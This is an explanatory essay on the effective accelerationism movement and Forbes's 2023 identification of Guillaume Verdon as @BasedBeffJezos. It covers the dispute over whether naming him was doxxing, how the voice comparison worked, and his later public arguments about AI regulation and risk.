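# Emily Baker-White's Beff Jezos story and the public profile of effective accelerationism

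## Effective accelerationism, the OpenAI crisis and the Forbes story

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members believe that technology, especially AI, should advance as fast as possible, guided by markets rather than regulators. The movement's best-known account was @BasedBeffJezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and for a year and a half few people knew who wrote it. On 1 December 2023, Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White identified the author as Guillaume Verdon, a 31-year-old French-Canadian physicist. Verdon had worked on quantum computing at Google and was running Extropic, which he founded in 2022 to build AI chips that use random physical fluctuations to compute.

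The movement defined itself against effective altruism (EA) and AI safety. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good. EA started with charitable giving, and some of its members now prioritise preventing a catastrophe from AI. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The two overlap, but many people work on AI safety without belonging to EA. Accelerationists call people in either camp "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

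### What the founders believe

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord posted to a newsletter on 10 July 2022, is the main early statement of the doctrine. Bayeslord is a co-founder who was still anonymous at the end of 2023. The two describe the post as "quickly put together", and it reads that way, but it does contain an argument that runs from physics to politics.

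The argument starts with thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that life arose because matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself in ways that take in and use up more energy. Jezos and bayeslord go further, writing that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can still do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy spread too thin to use). In their account, evolution is one case of this tendency, and intelligence is a faster version of it.

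For support they cite a result in statistical physics that carries the names of Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In simplified form it compares a process with the same process run backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is exponentially more likely than its own reversal, which is why broken eggs do not reassemble. But the formula does not rank different futures, so it does not imply that a civilisation burning more energy is more likely than one burning less. The founders need that claim but only assert it.

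The founders then turn this tendency into a goal. They argue that if the universe tends toward civilisations that use more energy, people should too, and they call this following the "will of the universe". Verdon later spoke of climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command. One reader objected under the original post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death would return nutrients to the ecosystem, and lectures her on nitrogen instead. The objection is a good one, because even if the founders were right about where nature is heading, it wouldn't follow that people should help it get there.

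The case for markets borrows from biology. By Ronald Fisher's theorem of natural selection, as the founders state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members: the more the members differ, the more selection has to work with. Jezos and bayeslord treat companies and states as "meta-organisms" under the same law, and capitalism as "a form of intelligence" that moves resources to whichever of them prove useful. Regulation does harm, on this view, because it makes everybody alike. They add that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, and that a hierarchy fails once a few people at the top go bad. A new technology should therefore go to the free market, and they contrast this with the "anti-AGI factions of EA". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human abilities.)

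Verdon applied this to AI risk in a long interview at the end of December 2023, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He argued that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so customers will refuse unreliable products and the market will select for safe ones. Fridman replied that markets suffer from poor information and bad-faith actors. Verdon answered that this is why free speech and free information matter. But this doesn't address the main worry. The people he calls doomers fear harms that would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit or pay damages, and liability wouldn't work in those cases.

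The most notorious line in the *Notes* is that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and ...". The founders want intelligence to spread to the stars, think it will have to leave biology behind to get there, and see no reason to regret that. Peter Park, an AI researcher who directs a safety advocacy group, called e/acc "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI". Verdon's own forecast is milder. He told Fridman that in the most likely future, humans who augment themselves with AI will exist alongside AI with no tie to biology. Both founders have also said repeatedly that they support alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. These positions are consistent for someone who trusts markets to keep AI useful to people, but to anyone without that trust, indifference to biology looks much like indifference to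 human survival.

The name mocks EA by imitation. Effective altruists use "effective" to claim that they have worked out carefully what does the most good, and the founders attached the word to the opposite advice about AI. "Accelerationism" is an older term. The British philosopher Nick Land wrote years earlier that capitalism and AI would collide in a "techno-capital singularity" that no one could contain, and Jezos and bayeslord credit him with the idea of capitalism as intelligence. Land has since endorsed far-right ideas about race and authoritarianism, an association that Baker-White would bring up in her story.

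### From ten listeners to a nightclub

Beff Jezos tweeted "Introducing effective accelerationism" in May 2022. In The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he admits that the tweet was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly post, and several users replied asking what e/acc was. That month he and bayeslord began holding late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. Julia Steinberg of The Free Press reported that fewer than ten people listened at first. By December 2023 the sessions ran a few times a week and drew up to 10,000 listeners.

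Verdon wanted an ideology in which engineers were the heroes. He said in one of these sessions that friends who worked on powerful technologies were getting depressed "because the whole system tells them that they are bad". In *The Automation Race*, a December 2023 column, Kevin Roose of The New York Times recalled hearing about the group a year earlier and dismissing it as a fringe novelty in which bored tech workers turned "warmed-over Ayn Rand into edgy memes".

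Powerful people changed his mind. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, started joining the audio rooms and put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile. Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, signalled his support. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replied to a Beff Jezos tweet with the joke "you cannot out-accelerate me", but that is far from joining the movement. The New Atlantis also names Chris Prucha of the software company Notion, Ciaran Lee of Intercom and the science investor Jim O'Neill as sympathisers. An endorsement could be as little as adding "e/acc" to a profile, so the list is better evidence of fashion than of belief in the movement's thermodynamics. The musician Grimes, a friendly critic, warned the founders in an audio session in March 2023, "You are freaking people out."

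On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the website of his firm, a16z. It ends with a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" that begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. They come first only because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts ahead of the letter A, but Andreessen had included two anonymous Twitter accounts alongside Ada Lovelace, Adam Smith and John von Neumann. The movement now had prominent critics too. Fortune (2023) counts among them the columnist Ezra Klein, who that month described what he called reactionary futurism as "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice".

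Three weeks later, e/acc made its public debut at a party called "Keep AI Open". On Monday 6 November, a few hours after OpenAI held an event for developers in San Francisco, hundreds of people filled a three-storey nightclub several blocks away. Grimes played a DJ set. One banner read "Accelerate or Die", and a sign with a diagram of a neural network read "Come and Take It". The party's name referred to open-source AI, software that anyone can use and modify. Roose notes that e/acc's adherents prefer this to AI controlled by big corporations.

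### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, eleven days after the party and a day after he took part in a panel at a summit of Asian and Pacific business leaders. OpenAI (2023) announced that he was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost the chairmanship of the board. Matt O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press wrote that Altman had become one of Silicon Valley's most sought-after figures within a year of ChatGPT's release.

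The new arrangement lasted a weekend. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the company that became Twitch, replaced Murati on 19 November. Murati had been pressing for Altman's return. Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing. By The Free Press's count, about 770 employees threatened to quit if Altman did not come back. The company reinstated him on Tuesday 21 November, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. Commentators soon blamed effective altruism for the crisis.

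### The Forbes story

Baker-White's story appeared ten days later, on the evening of Friday 1 December, under the headline "Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?" The most detailed description of it is in *Thot Police*, an attack Mike Solana published the next day in his newsletter Pirate Wires. Solana names Alex Konrad, a technology journalist at Forbes, as a contributor and quotes many of Baker-White's phrases. She called the account "provocative" and its ideas "extreme", and described its aim as "unfettered, technology-crazed capitalism". She described the movement's hats, shirts and party, and cited sceptical academics from Stanford and the University of Chichester. She also traced the idea of "hyperstition" (a belief that helps to make itself true) to Nick Land. Solana read that passage as a hint that Verdon was a racist, though in the sentence he quotes,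 the charge is against Land.

Verdon had agreed to an interview for the piece. The newsletter writer Deana wrote in *e/acc memelord Beff Jezos, doxxed* that he came across in it as a "gentle Canadian" who was in on his own joke, and that he said he played Jezos over the top partly because "it's what gets algorithmically amplified".

Verdon had kept the Beff Jezos account, his own name and his company separate, and Forbes had to connect them to identify him. He told Fridman that he had picked up the habit of secrecy at X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company, where staff do not discuss their projects even with other Googlers. He said the reporters went through filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, to which companies report when they raise money from investors, and looked at his private Facebook account. They also had recordings of Verdon's public talks under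 his own name and of Beff Jezos talking for hours on Twitter Spaces. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compared the two voices, and Verdon agreed when Fridman suggested that the match came mainly from this comparison.

A comparison of this kind does not produce a name. As Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, explain, the examiner asks how much likelier the features of the speech are if one person made both recordings than if two different people did. The answer is a likelihood ratio:

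LR = P(features | same speaker) / P(features | different speakers)

In the automated version, software reduces each recording to a set of acoustic features, and a neural network turns those into a profile of the speaker, removing as much as it can of the effects of the microphone, room and phone line. A statistical model scores how alike the two profiles are. The examiner then runs the same system on pairs of recordings whose speakers are known, made under similar conditions, to learn how often a score that high comes from one person and how often from two. Durán and colleagues warn that the ratio means little if those test recordings do not resemble the ones in the case. A conference talk and a compressed audio chat are recorded under quite different conditions. A 2025 commentary on a study of firearms evidence also cites tests in which shorter recordings pushed the ratio toward 1, which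 favours neither answer, but there was plenty of speech available for Beff Jezos.

Even a high ratio must be combined with other evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ratio is 1,000 and that any of 10,000 people could be the speaker. The odds that a given match is the right man are then only about 1 to 10, because roughly ten of the others would also match by chance. If biographical clues and company filings have already narrowed the candidates to ten, the same ratio gives odds of more than 100 to 1. Forbes therefore needed both the clues and filings to narrow the candidates and the voice test to identify the speaker among them. Nobody disputes the result, since Verdon confirmed it.

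His account of the last days before publication is the only detailed one. In it, a reporter approached on "the Thursday" without having all the pieces, then colleagues at Forbes pooled their notes and "now they had way too much". The reporters contacted his investors, who told him the story was coming and asked what he meant to do. For the founder of a young company, he said, investors are the nearest thing to a boss. He was most alarmed to hear that his identity was a matter of "public interest", when he had only just reached 50,000 followers. Solana, who had seen some of Baker-White's emails, also reported that she and her editors had settled on public interest as their justification for naming him. That same weekend, people began arguing about whether it was a sufficient reason and whether naming him was "doxxing" (publishing private information about someone against their will).

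Verdon decided to pre-empt the Forbes story. Extropic disclosed its existence and named some of its leaders, and Verdon announced that he was Beff Jezos because, he told Fridman, "they had me cornered at that point". The day after the story appeared, he posted a photograph of himself under his real name.

People disagree about how the story affected the movement. Some think it helped by giving e/acc a publicly identified founder with a grievance and a company to promote. Others think it did harm by removing the mystique of an anonymous account and tying the ideas to one man who answered to investors. Still others think it mattered little because the OpenAI crisis had already made the movement known.

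## The dispute over naming Verdon

The one reason Forbes gave for printing Verdon's name, according to readers who quoted the story when it appeared, was that it believed the disclosure was in the public interest because Jezos's influence was growing. This matches what Solana found in Baker-White's emails. The readers also quoted a parenthesis in which Forbes denied that naming the author of a well-known account was doxxing. Solana adds that Alex Konrad defended the story on X (formerly Twitter), but doesn't relay his reasons. Neither reporter had answered Solana's questions by the time he published. Journalists who had defended similar stories the year before gave a fuller argument.

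### The case for naming him

In February 2022 Katie Notopoulos of BuzzFeed News named founders of the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of NFTs (digital collectibles traded on a blockchain). That April, Taylor Lorenz of The Washington Post named Chaya Raichik as the author of Libs of TikTok, a Twitter account that mocked liberals and LGBTQ+ people. Critics accused both reporters of doxxing. Tamkin (2022), in *Who has the right to be anonymous?*, replied that finding out who runs "a politically influential account or a potentially lucrative business" is reporting, and quoted Notopoulos: "How do you hold them accountable if you don't know who they are?" Tamkin would protect whistleblowers and dissidents, but she thought the founders and Raichik wanted the privacy of ordinary citizens while exercising public influence.

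While Verdon ran the influential Beff Jezos account, which led a movement that opposed AI regulation and had the backing of powerful investors, he also ran Extropic, a potentially lucrative AI hardware business. SiliconANGLE's *Extropic raises $14.1M to build 'physics-based computing' hardware for generative AI* (2023) lists among the company's backers Kindred Ventures, which led the round, and executives from Adobe, Shopify and several AI start-ups. Extropic (2023) appealed to recruits who wanted to "push the physical limits of generative AI". A law that capped the computing power developers could use, or that delayed new models, might well shrink the market for such hardware. Readers of Beff Jezos in November 2023 could not have known that the author had a financial interest in AI regulation.

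Verdon may have held the same views without a company, but he saw the two as connected. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that thermodynamics had created "a synergy between my two identities", because he used the same physics to design devices and to think about society. He also said that his community called out AI companies whose safety proposals might be useful for regulatory capture, in which a company bends the rules to its own advantage. That criticism is about who profits from an idea, which is hard to reconcile with his wish to have his own ideas judged without reference to his job.

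This conflict of interest seems to me the best reason for naming him, but Forbes cited his influence instead.

### The case against

Solana mainly objects that Verdon was too unimportant to expose. He describes a Canadian with an "early-stage startup" and about 50,000 followers, and e/acc as a funny meme that two famous investors happened to like. He believes Andreessen and Garry Tan were the real targets, and that Forbes meant to warn every anonymous poster around them. He infers this motive from the story's tone and quotes nothing from Baker-White's emails that supports it.

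Solana's defence of anonymity is stronger. Nikki Haley, then a Republican presidential candidate, had recently suggested banning anonymous posting on social media, then softened the proposal. Solana grants that requiring real names would remove bots and foreign agents and make the internet more pleasant. But he argues that Haley, who already has power, could only gain from such a ban, while people without power would lose their protection. Political writers in the early United States used pseudonyms, and he thinks anonymous authors have recently done valuable work on subjects where dissent is risky, especially public health.

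Verdon gave Fridman more personal reasons for using a pseudonym. He said he had started the account to escape the pressure of being accountable for all his statements, and found that he had been censoring his thoughts as well as his speech. The pseudonym also let him see whether people would listen without knowing his job or achievements, which he compared to restarting a video game already knowing how to beat it. Once the companies he criticised knew his name, he said, they knew "where to apply pressure to silence me or maybe the community".

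A founder who depends on investors can reasonably fear pressure, and reporters had already contacted Verdon's investors. There is little sign that they abandoned him, since Extropic announced its funding three days after the story. Pressure could still come later, or from customers and business partners, and it could influence other pseudonymous writers whose cases never make the news.

Fridman argued that protecting anonymous accounts also protects large numbers of convincing bots. Verdon answered that AI systems would eventually make good points too and should have free speech. Fridman replied that swarms of bots could reduce the variety of opinion that Verdon wanted to preserve. Pseudonyms may help readers judge an argument on its merits, but they also make it harder to tell how many people are behind a group of accounts.

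### Support from opponents of e/acc

Some of the angriest reactions came from people who thought Verdon was badly wrong about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 305* that he disagreed with Jezos on the issues but that "doxxing isn't acceptable". He blocked Baker-White on X, promised not to link to Forbes for at least a year, and said he would never give its journalists an interview.

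Alexander had been through something similar. "Scott Alexander" is a pseudonym, and in 2020 he agreed to an interview with a New York Times reporter who was profiling his blog, Slate Star Codex. He closed the blog when he learned that the article would reveal his identity, according to The Desk's *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow anonymity* (2020). In *Still Alive*, his later account, he recalls that technology figures organised a refusal to give the Times interviews. He also rejects his supporters' conspiracy theories that the Times was retaliating or trying to crush a competitor, and says the reporter had simply heard from a reader that the blog would make a good story. His account is a reason to be cautious about Solana's theory about Forbes.

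Alexander thought Verdon had a stronger claim to privacy than he did. People had excused the Times because Alexander had revealed his real name elsewhere, whereas Forbes had to use voice analysis to identify Jezos. He hoped even those people would agree that Forbes had crossed a line.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went further in principle, telling his readers not to doxx people even for advocating policies the readers believe are likely to kill everyone they love. He saw nothing wrong with a pseudonym that builds up a reputation over time. This partly answers Notopoulos, because readers can hold the person behind a long-lived pseudonym to past statements, though they can't use the pseudonym to find out what that person has invested in.

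Mowshowitz also remarked that he had yet to see anyone defend Forbes. He was describing the people he followed, many of whom would have remembered what happened to Alexander. Solana's article, which Mowshowitz discussed in the same post, mentions that Konrad defended the story and that another journalist argued Verdon had been complicit in his own unmasking. Baker-White had reshared that journalist's post. The known defenders of Forbes were reporters. Alexander and Mowshowitz were on the same side as Solana, so the dispute looks more like a quarrel between journalists and independent writers than one between the two sides of the AI debate.

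### What counts as doxxing

Forbes used a narrow definition of doxxing. According to the readers who quoted it, the word meant harassment that reveals private information, such as an address or phone number, without consent and with malicious intent. Fridman similarly told Verdon he thought it referred to finding out where somebody lives. The broad definition includes publishing a name against its owner's wishes. An X user proposed a Community Note (a correction that appears under a post if enough other users rate it helpful) accusing Forbes of doxxing in this broad sense. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) lists that note as still needing more ratings.

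Scholars don't fully support either side. *Doxxing* (2021), a review of research on the subject, defines the term to include publishing "personally identifying information", which covers a name, and adds that this is "usually with malicious intent". Because the definition doesn't require malice, Forbes could have doxxed Verdon without meaning him harm.

Even the narrow definition of doxxing doesn't separate good reporting from bad. *Thinking Outside the Dox* (2022) discusses reporting on whether Eric Adams, a leading candidate for high office, had misled voters about where he lived. That reporting was about his address, and most people would call it investigative journalism. Solana is right that arguing over the word "doxxing" mostly postpones the moral question.

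American law doesn't depend on the word "doxxing" either. Verdon told Fridman he had believed doxxing was illegal until it became a matter of public interest, which is nearly backwards. Freedom Forum's *What Is Doxing and Is Doxing Illegal?* explains that publishing personal information is not in itself illegal in the United States, but a publisher can lose constitutional protection by making true threats or intentionally inflicting emotional distress. Revealing a highly offensive personal fact can also be an invasion of privacy if the fact has no bearing on a matter of public concern. Freedom Forum's example is very different from naming a company's founder. In 2016, the neo-Nazi publisher Andrew Anglin printed a Montana woman's name, address and phone number and urged his readers to contact her.

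Some people took Verdon's interview as evidence that he had consented to the story. But according to the note rated in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), Forbes knew who he was before he agreed to talk, and Solana says that he talked under "extreme emotional duress". If they are right about the order of events, the interview shows only that he wanted a say in a story he couldn't stop. Dated messages between Verdon and Baker-White would settle this and show whether she threatened him or merely asked for comment.

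### How much influence is enough

Verdon asked Fridman where the line should be. Tamkin, who defends naming influential people, asked the same question about smaller accounts and didn't answer it. Libs of TikTok had more than half a million followers, ten times as many as Beff Jezos. In a statement reported in Mediaite's *Washington Post Defends Taylor Lorenz in Statement Highlighting News Value*, the Post's Cameron Barr justified naming Raichik on two grounds, that she had had "significant impact on public discourse" and that her identity was already public knowledge on social media. AllSides' *Was Libs of TikTok Doxxed by The Washington Post?* reports that an AllSides staff member found her name in a domain registration in under two minutes. Forbes had no such record to cite, so its case had to depend more on influence, even though Verdon's account was much smaller.

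But follower counts are a poor measure of influence here, because an account with few readers can matter a great deal if those readers run AI companies. Verdon told Fridman that "a lot of executives" at AI companies "really cared what our community thought about any move they may take". He meant this as a defence of anonymity, but it is the best evidence against Solana's claim that Verdon had no influence worth reporting. Mowshowitz disputed Solana's separate claim that e/acc is only a funny meme and not a movement, pointing out that memes don't write manifestos or put badges of loyalty in people's profiles. He still condemned Forbes, so it is possible to take e/acc seriously as a movement and oppose naming its founder.

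Verdon had an interest in exaggerating his importance, and an executive who jokes with an account isn't necessarily taking its advice. Better evidence would be private messages between Verdon and executives or officials, or a company decision or change to a bill that somebody involved traced to the account. Without such evidence, the case for his influence rests on endorsements and his own claims. These make him a legitimate subject for a profile, but they are weak grounds for overriding his wish to remain anonymous.

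### Disclosing the interest without the name

When BuzzFeed named the Bored Ape founders, the former Facebook employee Antonio García Martínez asked, "What public interest is served?", according to Vice's *Bored Apes, BuzzFeed and the Battle for the Future of the Internet*. He was also among the people who talked to Verdon on Upstream's podcast episode *E36* (2023). The episode was released a week after the Forbes story and included a segment on why journalists should get to decide who stays anonymous. Naming the Bored Ape founders served an obvious public interest because people were buying things from them. Beff Jezos's readers were mostly getting opinions, and a reader can allow for a writer's financial interest without knowing the writer's name.

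A commenter on *My interview with Cade Metz on his reporting about Slate*, an interview with the Times reporter in Alexander's case, argued that an article about Charlie Sheen's influence on film does not need his birth name, Estévez, but that one about his childhood and parents would presumably include it. By the same reasoning, an article about e/acc's ideas could have left Verdon out, while one about his commercial interests needed at least some facts about his business.

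Forbes could have disclosed Beff Jezos's conflict of interest without his real name, by describing him only as the founder of a venture-backed start-up making AI hardware. Readers would have had to take Forbes's word for it, though, and they couldn't have checked later whether a policy he promoted helped his company. To protect him, the description also had to be vaguer than "a former Google quantum physicist who founded an AI chip company in 2022", which would fit very few people. But it had to be more informative than "someone who works in AI", which would fit much of the movement. Forbes could probably have found a description between the two, which weakens the argument that his financial interest required his name.

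Whether naming Verdon was justified depends partly on what he used the account for. If he had pushed for particular rules on chips or computing power that would have helped Extropic, readers would have had good reason to want the company's name, and his with it. If he only cheered on technology in general, a short description of his business would have been enough. It would also matter whether Forbes or Verdon proposed withholding his name in return for a public statement of his business interest. Neither Verdon nor Solana mentions such an offer.

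By December 2024 Verdon was discussing AI policy openly as Extropic's co-founder. Topics in Reason's interview *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) include why open-source AI doesn't need regulation, a "Second Amendment for AI" and the future of the American chip industry. Listeners could consider his opinions in light of his business, which readers of Beff Jezos could not do a year earlier.

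## Verdon and Extropic in public after the story

Within three days of the Forbes story, Verdon had confirmed that he was Beff Jezos, and Extropic had announced a seed round (a start-up's first large investment) of $14.1 million. Extropic had secured the money before the story appeared, so the investment is not evidence that Forbes helped Verdon. Before the end of the month, Lex Fridman released an interview with him that lasted almost three hours. Mowshowitz, who thinks Verdon's plan for the future is terrible, called owning the name and promoting the company "totally the right strategic play".

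### An announcement ahead of schedule

On Monday 4 December Extropic named eight investment firms and fifteen individuals as backers, more than a founder could recruit over a weekend. The company hadn't been a complete secret either. According to BetaKit's *Founded by Alphabet alums, Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic*, the news site The Information had reported that summer that Extropic, previously called Qyber, was working on a chip to run large language models.

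The story changed the timing of Extropic's announcement. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the company hadn't meant to announce anything that week, but "we got our hand forced". The resulting post began as an "incoming transmission from the future" and contained little useful information about chips and no test results. BetaKit called it "cryptic". SiliconANGLE's reporter tried to infer the product from what AI chips generally need, and warned that a chip for language models would have to compete with Nvidia's.

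Two of the investors, Garry Tan and Chris Prucha, also publicly sympathised with e/acc. Verdon didn't tell Fridman whether his backers had known who wrote the Beff Jezos account. But he recalled them warning him that the reporters had "figured out everything", which suggests some of them knew there was something to find. He also said people who met him had been telling him "You are Beff" before Forbes did. If the persona helped him raise money, it did so before most of the public knew his name.

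Extropic's post left Beff Jezos out of Verdon's biography, though it celebrated "wielding the techno-capital machine", which is e/acc vocabulary. SiliconANGLE didn't mention the persona either. BetaKit put "Run by @BasedBeffJezos" directly under its headline, and later reporters mostly did something similar. Nearly two years later, a WIRED report quoted in Briefly's *Extropic Aims to Disrupt the Data Center Bonanza* introduced Verdon as a "sometimes controversial online persona" who became notorious before founding the company. That order is wrong, because he founded Extropic in 2022, around the time he co-wrote the e/acc manifesto, when hardly anyone had heard of Beff Jezos.

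### Old hosts and new ones

Verdon already had access to podcasts and powerful listeners when he was anonymous. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) is a transcript of a March 2023 conversation with Marc Andreessen in which Verdon, as Beff, described how he and his friends had bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety". He and bayeslord also appeared anonymously on Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, with the podcasters Erik Torenberg and Nathan Labenz and the entrepreneur Dan Romero. Verdon gave his inside story on Upstream on 8 December, with Torenberg as host and Labenz, Romero and bayeslord again taking part.

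Fridman's audience was much broader. He and Verdon seem to have recorded their conversation about ten days after the Forbes story, since Verdon refers to the funding announcement as "last week". Fridman released the conversation on Friday 29 December. The next day Fortune published Mollman (2023), *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, an article based on Verdon's defence of billionaires. Verdon had said that getting rich by investing well is "kind of a proof of stake voting", a way of earning the right to decide where more money goes.

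The cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released its interview with Verdon, *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, on 12 February 2024. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale presented him as the founder of a "cultural counterforce" to doomers. In July 2026 the physicist Steve Hsu still introduced him as best known for e/acc in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a Manifold interview recorded for the documentary *Machine God*.

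These hosts wanted to talk about the movement far more than the company. The chapter on Extropic lasts five minutes in the Upstream episode, less than nine minutes in Fridman's, and less than four minutes in the two-hour version that Bankless gave its early listeners. Manifold's chapter list has none on Extropic. The publicity may have helped Verdon recruit engineers who liked his ideas, but a potential chip buyer would have learned very little from it.

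### What he told Fridman about AI

Fridman tested Verdon's claim that markets and liability will make AI safe by reading out four proposals from a recent paper by the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and many others:

- AI labs should give independent auditors access.
- Governments and companies should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- Companies should adopt safety measures if they find dangerous capabilities in their models.
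- Tech companies should be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

Verdon called the one-third figure "very arbitrary" and said companies would spend whatever it took to make their products reliable enough to sell. He expected auditing firms to "naturally pop up", because customers would want independent benchmarks. He had already endorsed liability. He never answered the proposal on dangerous capabilities and went on to say he feared that big companies and the government would form an AI cartel. He wanted "separation of AI and state".

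The proposal Verdon skipped is the hardest for his position. Customers who look for an audited product mainly want to know that it works. A model that can help somebody build a weapon may still work well for its buyers while endangering people who didn't buy it. Liability could cover some of these cases, but only if legislatures and courts extend it to them, so Verdon's market solution depends on the state more than he admitted.

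Fridman also raised AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI development is an evolutionary process and that natural selection will favour AI systems over humans. Verdon agreed that the process is evolutionary, but said that people only pay to run systems that are useful to them, and that this pressure will shape AI much as breeding turned wolves into dogs. The comparison holds as long as people do the choosing, but Hendrycks is worried about AI systems that no longer need people. Verdon's only response to that concern was that humans working with AI are "a very powerful combination" and that it wasn't clear pure AI would displace them. Fridman pointed out that people can't foresee all the consequences of this process, and Verdon replied that the upside was just as large. When Fridman asked for a middle ground between stopping AI and going ahead at full speed, Verdon said that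 "the market will exhibit caution".

He refused to estimate "p(doom)", the probability that AI eventually kills all or most humans. One reason he gave was that evolution has made people dwell on frightening futures, so they don't sample the possibilities fairly. The other was chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error in what you know now grows roughly as

error(t) ≈ error(0) × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how quickly similar starting points drift apart. If the error doubles every year, after ten years it is about a thousand times larger. Verdon said that anyone who could predict the future that well would be rich from trading stocks.

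Chaos rules out detailed forecasts, but rough ones can survive it. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Montreal on a particular day next January, but everyone knows it will be colder than in July. Verdon made rough forecasts himself in the same conversation. He said the most likely future was one in which humans augment themselves with AI, and that a few people seizing control of AI had "a much higher likelihood" than the doomers' scenarios, which he compared to *The Terminator*. His argument that the future is too chaotic for the doomers' estimates would rule out these forecasts too.

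His challenge to the doomers was better. He asks them to list the chain of events leading to catastrophe and give each step a probability, and says he usually finds one that is very unlikely. Long chains are indeed less likely than they seem, since ten steps that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, have only about an 11% chance of all happening. But this limits the total risk only if there is a single route to catastrophe, and people who worry about AI usually have several in mind.

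Verdon's greatest fear was concentrated power, and his example was the OpenAI board crisis. "We almost lost OpenAI to this ideology," he said, meaning the wish to slow AI down, and he later said that effective altruists were "literally controlling the board of OpenAI". He compared the company to a badly designed quantum computer. Engineers spread quantum information over many components so that no single fault destroys it, but at OpenAI "a couple board members" could nearly bring down the organisation. He offered no evidence that ideology had driven the board, which had given Altman's lack of candour as its reason. His point about concentrated power doesn't depend on the board's motive, since a small board can wreck a company for any reason.

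Fridman then asked whether an advanced AI could itself become the dictator. Verdon doubted it, arguing that one mind has never been the best way to run a large system. He said that even an AI chief executive would struggle to absorb the information if 10,000 employees all reported to it. This suggests that a centralised AI would govern badly, but plenty of dictators have governed badly and stayed in power. Fridman said he hoped AI had no failure modes that human institutions don't have. Verdon pointed to the competition so far among OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral.

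He was more conciliatory than Beff Jezos usually is. He said he would support AI safety work if nobody else were doing it, and that the best balance between centralisation and decentralisation is "always somewhere in the middle". He also said e/acc was "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem" so that the two sides would eventually talk. He attacked the US executive order on AI of October 2023, claiming that under it "everybody needs to register their GPU", the type of chip that runs most AI, but the order's reporting rules were for developers of the most powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters. Earlier in the interview, he had complained that the world depends on too few chip suppliers and said his own work was meant to change that.

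### The debates

Verdon told Fridman that e/acc was now big enough for "serious debates". His own record of debating was mixed. By Mowshowitz's account, Verdon had earlier backed out of a debate with Hendrycks. Around the time of the Forbes story, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to debate him. Verdon refused and accused Patel of being a crypto grifter, though he had earlier been keen to appear on Patel's show. Patel then offered to debate live and without a moderator, in case Verdon was worried about fairness, but Verdon declined again.

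Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Machine Learning Street Talk released the debate as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. It lasted more than two and a half hours, and the chapter labelled "AI discussion" starts an hour in. The longest chapter, at 36 minutes, is on institutions and regulation.

In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Mowshowitz described more than one version of Beff Jezos. He liked the first, who asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which lack good answers. He had less patience with a second, more civil version, who got carried away with physics metaphors and wouldn't "fully own or disown each of his positions". Forbes had identified Verdon as the person behind the account, but it was still hard to tell which of the account's opinions he would defend. Even so, Mowshowitz said he would welcome the civil version into a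 discussion, a more favorable view than he had expressed of the account in December.

### Counting followers

Verdon said he had about 50,000 followers just before the story appeared. Michelle Santiago Cortés reported 67,100 in *E/acc rising*, probably in the week after the story. Her article is undated, but she wrote that Forbes had "just revealed" his name, and the same newsletter links to news of layoffs at Spotify and the Canadian broadcaster CBC, which both announced on 4 December.

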